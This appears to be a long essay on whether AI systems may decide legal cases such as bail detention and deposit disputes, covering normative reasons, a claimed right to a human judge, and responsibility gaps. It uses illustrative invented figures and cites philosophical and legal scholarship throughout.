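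Juries are a harder problem for the argument because they give no reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful. He suggests several answers, for example that each juror has a normative but secret basis for voting, but he isn't sure any of them fully succeeds. If a secret basis is good enough, the case against machines rests almost entirely on the third premise.

### Do present systems reason only from correlations?

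Ebrahimi Afrouzi supports that premise with a description of how AI works. He argues that when people say an AI system decides a case, they really mean that it predicts which outcome humans would regard as correct. Better data and more computing power can make the prediction more accurate but can't turn it into another kind of reasoning.

He limits the argument to systems that learn from data, so it doesn't apply to the program for British nationality law. That program derived its answers from the statute's rules, which by his standard are about as normative a basis as possible.

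The premise is out of date as a description of how developers train language models. They start by training a model to predict text, but they often train it further by rewarding answers that pass a check, such as a correct solution to a maths problem or a program that runs, rather than guesses at what a person would say. This doesn't refute the premise, because the second stage rewards whatever internal process gets the answer right, and that process might still be sophisticated pattern matching. But training is weak evidence of how a system decides. Law students also learn from past judgments and examiners' marks, and we don't conclude from this that they can't follow a rule.

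How models behave is more relevant. When the governing rule changed in the car accident case, GPT-5's answers changed as the law required. We would normally use that as some of the evidence that a person was following a rule. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi grants that a machine might get every answer right, so correct behaviour can't refute him, and the evidence would have to come from inside the model.

There is a little evidence of that kind. Lindsey and colleagues found that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas internally represented Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento, which shows that it was using the intermediate fact to reach its answer. If researchers found that a model used a legal rule in the same way to reach a decision, it would be hard to deny that the rule was part of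 the basis for that decision. But a fact about Texas isn't a rule about what anyone ought to do, and the addition example shows that a model's internal steps may be quite unlike the ones it describes.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi would probably say that such a step is still only a correlation inside a machine. But a judge's reasoning also depends on brain cells, and a description of those cells wouldn't mention any rules. He answers that human reasoning is a higher-level process that can't be reduced to brain activity, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of its circuits. His opponents would dispute this. If a complete account of a judge's neurons is compatible with her following a rule, a complete account of a model's correlations may be compatible with the model following one too. The third premise could still be true, but he hasn't shown that it must be true of every future system,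 and the evidence on present systems is inconclusive.

Even if the argument is right, it may rule out less than it seems to. Ebrahimi Afrouzi exempts breathalysers and traffic lights because the demand comes from the law, and the device only supplies a fact that the law refers to. A deposit scheme could use that exemption if software dated the stain and a published rule determined who pays for stains that appeared during the tenancy. If the tenant asked why she had lost, the scheme could point to the rule. The same reasoning seems to cover a risk score combined with a law requiring courts to detain everyone who scores 6. Many people would find that combination more objectionable than a language model that reads the hospital letter, so the presence of a rule somewhere in the process can't be all that matters.

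The argument also leaves open how bad it is for a decision to lack a normative basis. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks governments should deal with backlogs by funding courts properly, but he accepts that the hard question is what price people would put on decisions made for normative reasons. A tenant who would otherwise abandon her claim might reasonably put that price below £900. The defendant, who faces weeks in jail, has much more reason to insist that whoever locks him up does so for reasons that could justify it.

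## Is there a moral right to be judged by a human being?

Suppose a future machine is fairer than human judges in every way anyone can measure: it is more accurate, more consistent and less biased, and its explanations reflect its actual reasons. A defendant who still wants a human judge needs a reason that doesn't depend on the machine's mistakes.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought people have a moral right to be judged by a human being. He argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers might be able to make judicial decisions but that people ought not to let them. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, described the book as being about the immorality of using computers for work that only humans ought to do.

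### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, attacked the book in a draft review that spring (McCarthy, 1976). He complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. McCarthy accepted that computers shouldn't do things that nobody should do, but he could not see what was wrong with a machine's psychotherapy if it cured people.

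Weizenbaum (1976) argued in *A Response to John McCarthy* that a computer learns about the world so differently from a human being that its intelligence will always be "alien" to some human concerns, though he denied having set any limit on how intelligent it could become. He also feared that a computer therapist would inevitably encourage patients to think of themselves as mere objects. He thought nobody should do this, and wrote that a surgeon, who has to treat the patient as an object while cutting, should still remember the whole person.

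McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that people who can neither see nor hear can develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's, despite having very different experiences. He also questioned a comparison with lobotomy, which Weizenbaum said "cures" some disorders but does terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that an operation that destroys essential parts of someone's personality doesn't cure them. He had no computer therapist to defend and thought it was too early to work on one.

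The same disagreement arises about judges. If a machine made defendants feel like objects, McCarthy could say that it wasn't yet a good judge and that its designers should fix this. That is a sensible reply to a worry about side effects, but it doesn't answer the objection that deciding someone's fate by machine treats him as an object even if he never feels like one. Weizenbaum mostly asserts this objection rather than arguing for it. McCarthy's example isn't decisive either. People who can't see or hear still have families, feel pain and know they will die, so they share much more with other people than a computer does.

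### Someone who could stand in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base an argument on one thing that judges and defendants share. They expect the usual case for human involvement, that people notice errors machines miss, to become less convincing as technology improves. Their own argument can be put in three steps:

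1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so anyone who judges a citizen should be liable to be judged in the same way.
2. Nobody can put a machine on trial or in jail.
3. A machine that judges citizens therefore violates their equality, even if it judges them well.

They call this ideal role-reversibility. A judge who could also be a defendant has reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I", and citizens who submit to such a judge are in a sense governing themselves. They would accept robot judges once robots can also be defendants. Their main example of role-reversibility is the criminal jury, whose members judge a stranger and then go back to living under the same law. They don't claim that this is why juries developed, but they think it is one of the best reasons to keep them.

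Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, added that role-reversibility makes mercy easier. In their view, a humane legal system needs mercy, which nobody could automate even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes the main objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, and that a society with AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end might be to stop judges from treating defendants as a lower class of people. A human judge immune from prosecution would be dangerous for that reason, but a machine has no class privileges to protect. If the legislators who approved the machine's rules could be arrested and judged under them, powerful people would still have to live with the results.

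Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that equality is valuable for its own sake. People may object to a foreign governor even if he governs kindly, because he isn't one of them. This is reasonable, but many human judges meet the ideal only in theory. A judge with a secure salary and a large house is unlikely ever to face a robbery charge. Judges may also find it easier to imagine themselves in the place of people like them, so mercy that depends on doing this could be distributed unevenly. Ash and colleagues found that Indian judges favoured defendants who shared their last name when the name was uncommon.

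The self-government argument applies directly to the robbery defendant, because the state is using force against a citizen. Mercy matters less in his case, since no court has found him guilty and he needs a sound estimate of his risk. In the deposit case, an adjudicator who has rented a flat may understand the tenant better. But settling a private dispute over £900 is hardly self-government, so the argument gives her little reason to insist on a human adjudicator.

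### Someone who understands what the decision will do

Other writers, including the philosopher John Tasioulas, connect the value of a human judge with the respect that one person can show another. One version of the argument goes like this:

1. To respect a person while deciding his fate, the decider must understand what the decision will mean for his life.
2. Only a being whose own life can go well or badly can fully understand that.
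3. A machine has no such life, so it can't show him this respect, whatever it decides.

The third premise may not be true of every future machine, but most people would accept it for a risk score.

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq disputes the link between human judges and dignity. He examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision in a 2020 article, which the legal scholar Cary Coglianese discusses in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Huq pointed out that going before a human judge in a crowded court can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger quickly ranks you, discusses your failings in public, and may be prejudiced or dislike you. Some people might feel more respected when judged by an impersonal machine. He also suspected that the wish for human contact depends on what people are used to, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary.

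Summarising arguments of this kind in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) adds that a fast decision can sometimes do more for a person's dignity than a slow one that involves a human. Someone waiting two years for a decision about her benefits can't plan her life.

Huq's objection shows that a human judge doesn't guarantee respect. The argument from dignity claims only that respect requires a human judge, so a defender can agree that many judges fail to show it. But the right then becomes more demanding, because it would entitle the defendant to a judge who has the time to consider what jail would do to him and who does so. A court that gives him four minutes with an exhausted judge hasn't honoured that right, so people who believe in it have as much reason to campaign for lighter caseloads as to campaign against machines.

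In the detention case, the judge's understanding can properly affect the result, because the statute requires her to consider the man's job and family ties. But an adjudicator deciding who stained the carpet has to ignore how badly the tenant needs £900 for her next flat, even if he understands it. If respect consists only of understanding a hardship he isn't allowed to act on, many tenants would not give up much to receive it.

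### Someone who can condemn a crime

Joel Feinberg, whose distinction between comparative and other complaints came up earlier, also distinguished punishment from mere penalties. A parking ticket and a fine for assault might cost the same, but the fine for assault also expresses condemnation. The philosopher Antony Duff thinks of punishment as communication with the offender, who is a member of the community and can understand and answer what it says about his crime. An argument against machine judges follows:

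1. Criminal punishment expresses the community's condemnation of what the offender did.
2. Only a moral agent, who can understand wrongdoing and answer for its own, can condemn someone.
3. A machine isn't a moral agent, so it can make an offender suffer but can't condemn him.

The obvious objection is that the community condemns the offender, and the judge only speaks for it. A machine could decide guilt and the sentence, and a person could announce the result. Trials already divide these tasks when a jury reaches a verdict and a judge who privately disagrees with it passes sentence.

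When a jury convicts, however, twelve people have considered the evidence and concluded that the defendant committed the crime. If a legislature adopted all of a machine's future verdicts, it would condemn people it had never heard of on evidence that nobody had considered. It is hard to see how a community can condemn a man if none of its members has formed a view about whether he did it.

An official could form that view by relying on the machine, as people rely on a DNA test. So the argument may require less than a human trial. It may be enough for a person to study the case, come to believe that the man is guilty, and take responsibility for saying so.

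This argument doesn't apply to either of the running cases, since neither involves punishment. Deciding that a tenant stained a carpet doesn't condemn her. The robbery defendant is legally innocent, so if jailing him did express condemnation, it would be wrong whoever ordered it. Under this argument, a machine may not convict a shoplifter and fine him $50, but may jail an unconvicted man for two months. Anyone who thinks that is backwards needs a different argument against letting machines order detention.

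### Someone citizens can hold to account

The last argument is that the state may use force against citizens only through people who have to explain their decisions to somebody who can judge them and impose consequences. A machine has no reputation, career or freedom to lose, so consequences mean nothing to it. So the state shouldn't use a machine to decide who goes to jail.

But people would still exercise power through the machine by choosing its aims, its data and how much risk to accept. Huq argues that machine decisions only seem to lack human judgment, because their designers have already built it in. Cox quotes other scholars who say "It's humans all the way down". Voters could remove a government that bought a terrible system, but they can't remove an American federal judge, who holds office for life. If the system's threshold for detention were published, they could also debate it,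 which they can't do when a judge keeps hers to herself.

This reply works well for policy but less well for a single decision. If the machine wrongly jails the robbery defendant, the minister or governor who approved the machine can truthfully say that she never considered his case, and perhaps nobody can fairly answer for the mistake. He needs someone who has the power to review his file and must justify the result. That person could review it after the machine decides, as long as she does so quickly, so the argument doesn't clearly require a human at the first hearing. The argument is weaker still for the deposit scheme, whose power over the parties comes mostly from their agreement to use it.

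### A right to a better decision

Huq thinks no argument of this kind establishes a general right to a human decision. Since people build every machine, he says, such a right could only mean a right to human judgment at a particular moment, after the machine has assessed the person. He looked for a principle that would make human judgment essential at that moment and didn't find one.

Huq points out that human officials often don't give reasons for their decisions. For example, the police stop people in the street without explaining why, and the US Supreme Court gives no explanation when it refuses to hear most appeals. Legislatures can change people's lives without offering a proper justification. Many human decisions also sort people into categories instead of treating them as individuals, and Huq doubts that the possibility of mercy is enough to create a right to a human decision. Humans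 may also be less accurate or more biased than machines.

Catherine Taylor's case, which Huq discusses and Cox retells, seems to count against Huq's position. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor's file, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The error came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. Huq would reply that human review helps Taylor now, but repairing the software works better in the long run because it protects everyone it would have confused with somebody else. He says people are due "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one".

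This shows that human review isn't enough, but Taylor could still have had a claim to it. She needed housing at the time, and repairing the software the following year would have been too late for her. An agency can both correct her file and repair the software.

Huq supports a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. His term is broader than the calibration at issue in the COMPAS dispute because it includes due process, privacy and equality. Coglianese agrees, and argues in The Regulatory Review that if machines do better in the ways that matter, there is at least an initial case against any right to a worse human decision. He notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute tool are more likely to come back than customers who never have a dispute. However, people who buy more also have more disputes, so the tool may not be the reason they return. Coglianese thinks people may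 eventually claim a moral or legal right to be judged by a machine.

Neither Coglianese nor Huq wants governments to replace officials with machines immediately. Coglianese calls for careful testing and repeated audits. Huq accepted that machines might be unsuitable for fundamental choices about values, and that many legal decisions involve such choices. But he was writing in 2020, when no computer could produce a passable moral argument. Cox doubts that Huq's exception will hold now that language models can write one.

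### Better by whose standard?

Cox's own reply to Huq and Coglianese is that a right to a better decision is "cold comfort" if we don't know what "better" means. She calls this problem normative uncertainty, or not knowing what one ought to do even when one knows all the facts. A machine might establish that the robbery defendant has exactly a 30% risk of missing court, but that wouldn't settle whether 30% is enough to jail him.

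She distinguishes this problem from two similar ones. The first is disagreement, which is different because people who disagree may each be certain, and someone deciding alone may be unsure. The second is getting a machine to do what its makers want. She illustrates it with a children's programme in which the children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and the robot puts the children in the bin. The children knew what they wanted but described it badly, whereas a legislature writing rules for a detention machine may not know what it should want.

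Designers usually solve this by picking the view they find most plausible and building the machine to follow it. Cox argues that this is irrational, using examples in which someone is unsure between two theories of how judges should decide. The following example adapts one of hers to detention, with invented views. One view is that courts may jail anyone with a risk above 25%, and the other is that jailing an unconvicted man on so weak a prediction is a grave injustice. The designers think there is a 90% chance that the first view is right.

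| | If the first view is right (90%) | If the second view is right (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jail him | Correct | Grave mistake |
| Release him | Minor mistake | Correct |

A machine that followed only the more plausible view would jail him. But if the grave mistake is 20 times as bad as the minor one, releasing him is the better choice, even though it is probably a mistake. If the minor mistake counts as 1, jailing him has an expected badness of 10% × 20 = 2, and releasing him has an expected badness of 90% × 1 = 0.9.

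In another of her examples, the favoured view permits either of two results and the other view permits only one. A machine built on the favoured view might choose the result that the other view forbids, even though both views permit the alternative.

Rival theories may have no common scale for measuring how bad a mistake is, in which case nobody can do the calculation above. Cox doesn't claim to know how to make all such decisions, but she asks how much we should decide at once, which she calls the "scope of choice". The makers of most machines have to settle thousands of future cases in advance. That suits driving, where there is no time to deliberate and even human drivers follow rules of thumb, such as not swerving for squirrels. A court often has time to think, and part of its job is to deal with hard cases that expose faults in the rules. For example, a judge who hears about the defendant's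 hospital stay may realise that her whole approach to missed court dates was wrong.

Her argument therefore supports flexible judging more than human judging. She suggests that a machine might be suitable as a judge if it recognised its own uncertainty and asked people questions as it went along. She also rejects the common argument that human judges are better because they explain their decisions. A judge who released the defendant because of a view she thought only 10% likely to be right would probably not say so in her written decision, so even a good judge's stated reasons may not be the ones she acted on.

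Cox's point matters for the assumption that the machine is fairer in every measurable way, because someone had to choose what to measure. But she doesn't show that real judges deal well with normative uncertainty. Some may just follow the first view they adopted. The systematic mistakes that Rambachan found among some New York judges are also hard to defend on any view of how much risk is too much. When a decision is wrong on every plausible view, as when a court jails a man because it confused him with someone else, Huq and Coglianese can still say that fewer such decisions would be better.

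Normative uncertainty matters much less in the deposit case. Reasonable people disagree about when a faint mark counts as ordinary wear, but none of them thinks a wrong answer is a grave injustice, so applying one published standard to everyone risks little.

### Can people give up the right?

Whether people can waive a right to a human judge depends on whom the right protects. If courts owe the defendant a human judge out of respect for him, he should be able to decline one. If the right serves democratic equality or the community's condemnation of crime, other citizens also have a stake, and his consent may not be enough. American federal courts already treat juries partly this way, since a defendant can waive a jury trial only if the prosecution and the court agree.

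Consent also has to be free. Suppose the deposit scheme offers a machine's decision tomorrow or an adjudicator's in six weeks, and the landlord and the tenant both choose the machine. The sum is limited, and adjudicators really do take six weeks. It seems disrespectful to tell two adults that they may not settle their dispute this way. But the scheme should not be allowed to slow the human route just to push people towards the machine.

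Suppose a court offers the robbery defendant a machine's decision tonight or a judge's on Monday. He may accept the machine only to avoid a weekend in jail, so we can't infer much from his choice about what he thinks of human judges. Banning the machine wouldn't help him, because he would spend the weekend in jail. The better remedy is to have a judge available tonight, so that he can choose either one without a longer wait.

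Whether defendants get a human judge by default also matters. According to The Regulatory Review, a 2022 White House document proposed letting people opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". A defendant without a lawyer may not know he can opt out, or may worry that refusing a more accurate AI judge will look suspicious. A court could ask every defendant whether they want a human judge, and keep the answer from whoever decides the case.

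### What a human-only rule would cost

In the invented example earlier, judges needlessly jailed 80 of every 1,000 defendants, and a machine jailed 50. In a city with 10,000 such defendants a year, insisting on human judges would mean jailing 300 more people who would have come back to court. If each spent four weeks in jail, that would add up to 23 years of needless imprisonment every year.

The table compares four arrangements. It assumes that 2,000 of the 10,000 defendants would miss court if released, that people who choose the machine are typical defendants, and that the machine's decisions don't influence judges.

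| | Jailed needlessly | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges decide every case | 800 | 1,000 |
| The machine decides every case | 500 | 900 |
| Each defendant chooses, and 60% choose the machine | 620 | 940 |
| The machine can release people, but only a judge can jail them | 300 | 1,300 |

Other rights also have harmful consequences. Because courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, some guilty people go free, and the public accepts that risk to protect defendants. A human-only rule is harder to justify in this way because much of the harm falls on defendants, the people it is supposed to respect. The 300 could say that they would rather have gone home than been sent to jail by a human being.

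A defender can answer that all 10,000 defendants benefit from facing a human judge, including the great majority whom the judge doesn't jail needlessly. Before his hearing, a defendant doesn't know whether he will be in that majority. He has an 8% chance of being jailed needlessly if a judge decides, compared with 5% if the machine does. Some defendants might accept the extra three percentage points to have a person hear them, while others might think that absurd. If the right belongs to the defendant, that disagreement is a good reason to let each defendant choose. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would keep some decisions for humans even if machines were demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense. But they would still have to tell a defendant who prefers the machine that his fellow citizens' interest in equality justifies a greater risk to his liberty.

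The last arrangement in the table avoids much of this conflict. The machine releases everyone it rates as safe enough, and a judge hears only the remaining cases. A human being therefore makes every decision to jail someone, which does much to answer the arguments from equality, respect and accountability. Needless jailing is also less common than when the machine decides alone, because the judge can release people the machine would have jailed.

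This results in 400 more missed court dates than if the machine decided alone. Release can also harm other people, and the victim of the robbery may want a human being to consider whether the man will come after her. If she too has a claim to be heard by a person, a machine shouldn't release him on its own.

In the deposit case, a tenant who chooses a human adjudicator over a more accurate machine mostly risks money. Suppose adjudicators get 10% of claims wrong and the machine gets 5% wrong. A tenant with a good claim who insists on an adjudicator then accepts an extra 5% chance of losing £900, an average loss of about £45. Some tenants would accept that to have a person read their account.

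## Who answers for a wrong decision made by a machine?

When a judge wrongly jails a man, the man knows who made the decision. Some philosophers think that when a machine does it, there may be nobody he can fairly blame. They call this a responsibility gap, and many people see it as a reason to have humans keep making such decisions, however good the machines become.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from how people normally divide responsibility for machines. The user is responsible for the results if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The manual matters because it gives the user control by describing what the machine will do.

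Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagined office lifts that keep adjusting to traffic by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings after installation. It also couldn't have removed the fault beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

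Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whether the machine itself could take the blame. In his example, an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The designers may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, and he compares blaming them for its choices to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who launched it didn't pick the target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense unless it can suffer, and Sparrow doubted that machines ever would. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

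1. We can fairly blame someone for a decision only if they could have foreseen and controlled it.
2. Nobody can foresee and control the particular decisions of a learning machine.
3. We can't blame the machine, because it can't suffer punishment.
4. So when such a machine makes a wrong decision, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use these weapons, because somebody must be able to take responsibility for every death in a war. He thought grieving relatives were entitled to know who was responsible for a death and the reasons for it. Matthias thought society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to change its morals and laws to deal with the gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the same reasoning under criminal law to today's AI agents, which have no legal personhood or intent and whose developers can't predict what they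 will do.

The second premise isn't true of every system a court might use. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors, so anyone can work out its scores in advance. A language model is less predictable, but a court could use a version that no longer learns and test it on thousands of old cases. The court would then know roughly how often the model is wrong, but not which future cases it would get wrong.

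Matthias seems too quick to dismiss this kind of statistical knowledge on the grounds that knowing 97% of lifts run well doesn't guarantee that yours will. We blame a man who fires into a crowd even though he can't predict whom he will hit. Likewise, officials deserve blame if they install a machine knowing that it will needlessly jail about 50 of every 1,000 defendants when they could easily have bought a better one. But if every available alternative, including human judges, would needlessly jail more people, they were right to take the risk. The responsibility gap is therefore most likely to appear when everyone involved has behaved well.

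### Looking for someone to blame

Suppose a court lets a language model decide by itself whom to detain. The robbery defendant's lawyer submits the hospital letter, but the model still treats the missed court date as an attempt to flee, and the defendant spends three weeks in jail.

The developer is at fault if it knew that the model often overlooked such letters and sold it anyway. If it tested the model carefully and told the court about the remaining errors, Sparrow's argument suggests that the court accepted the risk. The defendant might still try to sue the developer, but the law on such claims is unsettled. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a New York judge dismissed a case arising from AI-generated errors in a lawyer's brief and declined to take up product liability claims against OpenAI. The ruling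 left open whether such claims could succeed.

The court's administrators chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided how often to check its work. They are probably the most likely to have done something wrong, such as ignoring earlier complaints about medical letters, but they may have checked everything a sensible person would. The minister or other senior official who approved the system knew less about its faults than the administrators did. The legislature passed a general law allowing machine decisions, and some of its members voted against it.

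All of them can truthfully say they never decided to jail this man, and all may have done their jobs properly. They may still owe him something, because blame is only one kind of responsibility.

### Four things that can be missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the debate has focused too much on blame, which they call culpability, and that AI can create gaps in three other kinds of responsibility.

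Moral accountability is the ordinary duty to explain yourself to other people. A doctor who relies on a software diagnosis she can't explain to her patient loses some of her ability to do this. Public accountability applies to officials and public bodies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a vendor that publishes an annual report on its software isn't accountable if nobody can question it about the report or act on its answers.

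Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote certain shared goals. A gap arises when the people who build or use a system don't realise they have this duty, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

The two running cases differ in which kind is likely to be missing and how much it matters.

| Gap | Tenant wrongly refused her £900 | Defendant wrongly jailed |
|---|---|---|
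| Culpability | Matters little if the scheme pays her | Nobody deserves blame if the developer and the court took proper care |
| Moral accountability | Closed if a member of staff can reread her file and explain | Open if nobody can tell him why the letter didn't count |
| Public accountability | Closed if an outside body can question the scheme about its software | Open if the vendor keeps the model's workings secret from the court and the public |
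| Active responsibility | Open if the staff assume that the software needs no checking | Open if the court and the vendor each leave the testing to the other |

Only the culpability gap depends on everyone having behaved well. Institutions can usually close the others by changing how they work, for example by refusing to buy software from a vendor that won't answer questions. That may be difficult. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems have moved discretion from officials who met the public to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain the failures of welfare systems they had built for American states.

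### Many hands

Responsibility gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci connect them with the older "problem of many hands", which they trace to Thompson's work in 1980. When many people each contribute a little to a bad result, it can be impossible to find one who is responsible for it. Public schemes such as Robodebt went wrong without modern AI.

In the detention case, a police clerk might record the missed court date but leave out the hospital. An engineer might then set the system to read only the first 20 pages of a file, when the letter is on page 23, and a manager might skip a test to meet a deadline. None of these people did anything terrible, and a human judge who received only the first 20 pages would have made the same mistake. But automation can involve more people and create more places where information gets lost. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*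 (2025) draws on a 1996 paper by Nissenbaum to warn that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it loses its force.

Panels of human judges can produce gaps too. Suppose three judges may detain a man only if he is likely to flee and a curfew wouldn't stop him.

| | Likely to flee? | Would a curfew fail? | Detain him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
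| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each question separately, it detains him, although two of its three members think he should go home. Judge A had only one vote, and the other two can say they were against detention. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about procedures like this one. If a procedure never leaves a gap in responsibility and never fragments it among people who answer for different parts of the result, it must be a "dictatorship", in which one person determines the decision.

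A judge who sits alone decides the case alone, so a defendant knows whom to ask about the decision. That is harder to know with a panel, or with a machine that has a large staff behind it. But courts still use panels, particularly for appeals, so they already accept some loss of individual responsibility in return for better decisions.

### The wish to see someone punished

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) distinguishes between having no one to pay for a harm and having no one who deserves punishment for it. He thinks the law can fix the first problem. Under strict liability, for example, a company has to pay for harm its product causes even if it couldn't have foreseen that harm. A public insurance fund could pay where no company does.

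The second, which Danaher calls the retribution gap, is harder to close. He cites evidence that people punish those who break social norms even at a cost to themselves, and that they base the punishment more on what the wrongdoer deserves than on what would deter others. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone who deserves punishment, but the robots will lack the mental capacities to deserve it, and each of the many people who built them will deserve little blame or none. Danaher worries that the public will pick a scapegoat, not that guilty people will escape, since in these cases there are none.

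People might satisfy the wish by blaming the machine, as Basil Fawlty does in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* when he beats his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher points out that this would give companies a reason to build machines that draw blame away from the company. In the bail study described earlier, participants blamed AI systems about as much as they blamed people, so a vendor might deflect some blame by giving its detention software a name and a friendly face.

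*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues that the intuitions behind the retribution gap can be debunked. If so, people would do better to give up the wish for retribution than to search for someone to punish. That may be good moral advice, but officials will still have to deal with people who want someone punished. In courts, many more people are likely to demand punishment when a released man kills someone than when a man spends three needless weeks in jail. Officials who expect to be made scapegoats for a killing could protect themselves by setting the machine to jail more people.

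### Do the people who deploy the machine answer for it?

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage" because a system that can't bear responsibility can't take any away from people. The paper holds designers responsible for how they build the system, deployers for where they use it, and operators for checking its output, and concludes that using AI concentrates human responsibility. This is a useful answer to anyone who blames "the algorithm", and it closes the gap in active responsibility by telling people their duties before anything goes wrong. But it doesn't show that somebody has failed in a duty every time a machine makes a mistake, so a gap in culpability remains.

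Another answer, which Sparrow discussed as the usual military view, is that whoever chooses to use a machine accepts responsibility for everything it does. An officer who orders an artillery strike answers for shells that land in the wrong place, although he can't predict where each one will fall. Sparrow thought the comparison failed once a weapon chose its own targets, because the officer would then face punishment for decisions that weren't his. Schulzke disagreed, and argued in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can distribute responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

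Danaher considers a civilian version of this rule, in which senior managers know from the start that they will answer for their company's robots. Announcing the rule in advance makes it fairer, because managers can turn down the job, and gives them a reason to be careful. He suggests the rule may close the retribution gap but warns that it has pitfalls.

A court could adopt the rule by making its president answer for every detention the machine orders. Sparrow's objection has some force if the president could go to prison for a mistake she had no way to prevent, but much less if she only has to explain the mistake, put it right and perhaps resign. People often accept this kind of responsibility without having done anything wrong, as when a minister resigns over a failure in her department. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which surveys the recent debate, the philosopher Tigard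 has developed an account of responsibility that is corrective and forward-looking, and Goetze an account of vicarious responsibility based on people's "moral entanglement" with the systems they make.

The rule works better for the system as a whole than for a single defendant. If the machine decides 10,000 detention cases a year, that is about 40 every working day. The president can explain to a parliamentary committee why she chose it and how often it errs, but she can't know why it decided each case as it did. To answer the defendant's question, she would need staff who could quickly investigate his file and order his release.

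### Is some of the gap acceptable?

When a well-built bridge collapses in a freak accident, there may be nobody to blame, and people accept that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a reply by Simpson and Müller, who think we can accept blameless failures of AI on similar terms. In their view, the makers must reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person, and set the tolerance for failure as low as technology allows.

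These conditions are demanding, and a detention machine that jailed fewer people overall but exposed one neighbourhood to more needless jailing could fail the second. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the reply assumes we already know what reasonable care means for AI, as we do for bridges, when this is one of the main points in dispute. Courts also differ from bridge engineers because a court owes a man its reasons for jailing him, while an engineer doesn't owe each driver a reason why the bridge fell on him in particular. Simpson and Müller may be right that nobody has to be to blame, but a court still fails a man if it can't explain why it jailed him.

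Compensation also works better when the mistake can be proved. If the deposit scheme discovers that its software misread a date, it can pay the tenant £900 plus interest. The defendant in the hospital case can also prove that a mistake was made. But even with strict liability and a generous fund, most of the 50 defendants in every 1,000 who are jailed needlessly couldn't prove it, because nobody will ever know whether they would have returned to court if released.

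Danaher later went further and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they spare people tragic choices. The detention judge sometimes faces such a choice: if she releases the man, he may attack the victim again, and if she jails him, she may be locking up someone harmless for weeks. Handing the choice to a machine might spare her some distress, but the defendant gains nothing from her relief, and he may be better off with a judge who dreads jailing the wrong person. A court may also become too ready to jail people if nobody finds the choice painful.

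### Judges rarely pay for their mistakes

Judicial immunity casts doubt on the assumption so far that somebody answers when a human judge is wrong. It protects American judges from civil lawsuits over their judicial acts, even if they made a mistake, acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. It fails only if the act wasn't judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Courts apply it routinely. In June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a man's constitutional claims against judges over an earlier case of his (Ninth Circuit, 2026).

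The usual justification for shielding judges from lawsuits is that people who lose should appeal instead. Almost every case has a loser, and a detention judge who could be sued by anyone she jailed, or by the victims of anyone she released, might decide cases to protect her own savings.

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant tried to get around a judge's immunity by arguing that an AI system had made the decision. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada family court judge who had denied five of his motions in a single document. Yona's *No Can Sue* explains that Parlade called the motions frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters, and took this as proof that she had relied entirely on AI and hadn't read the results.

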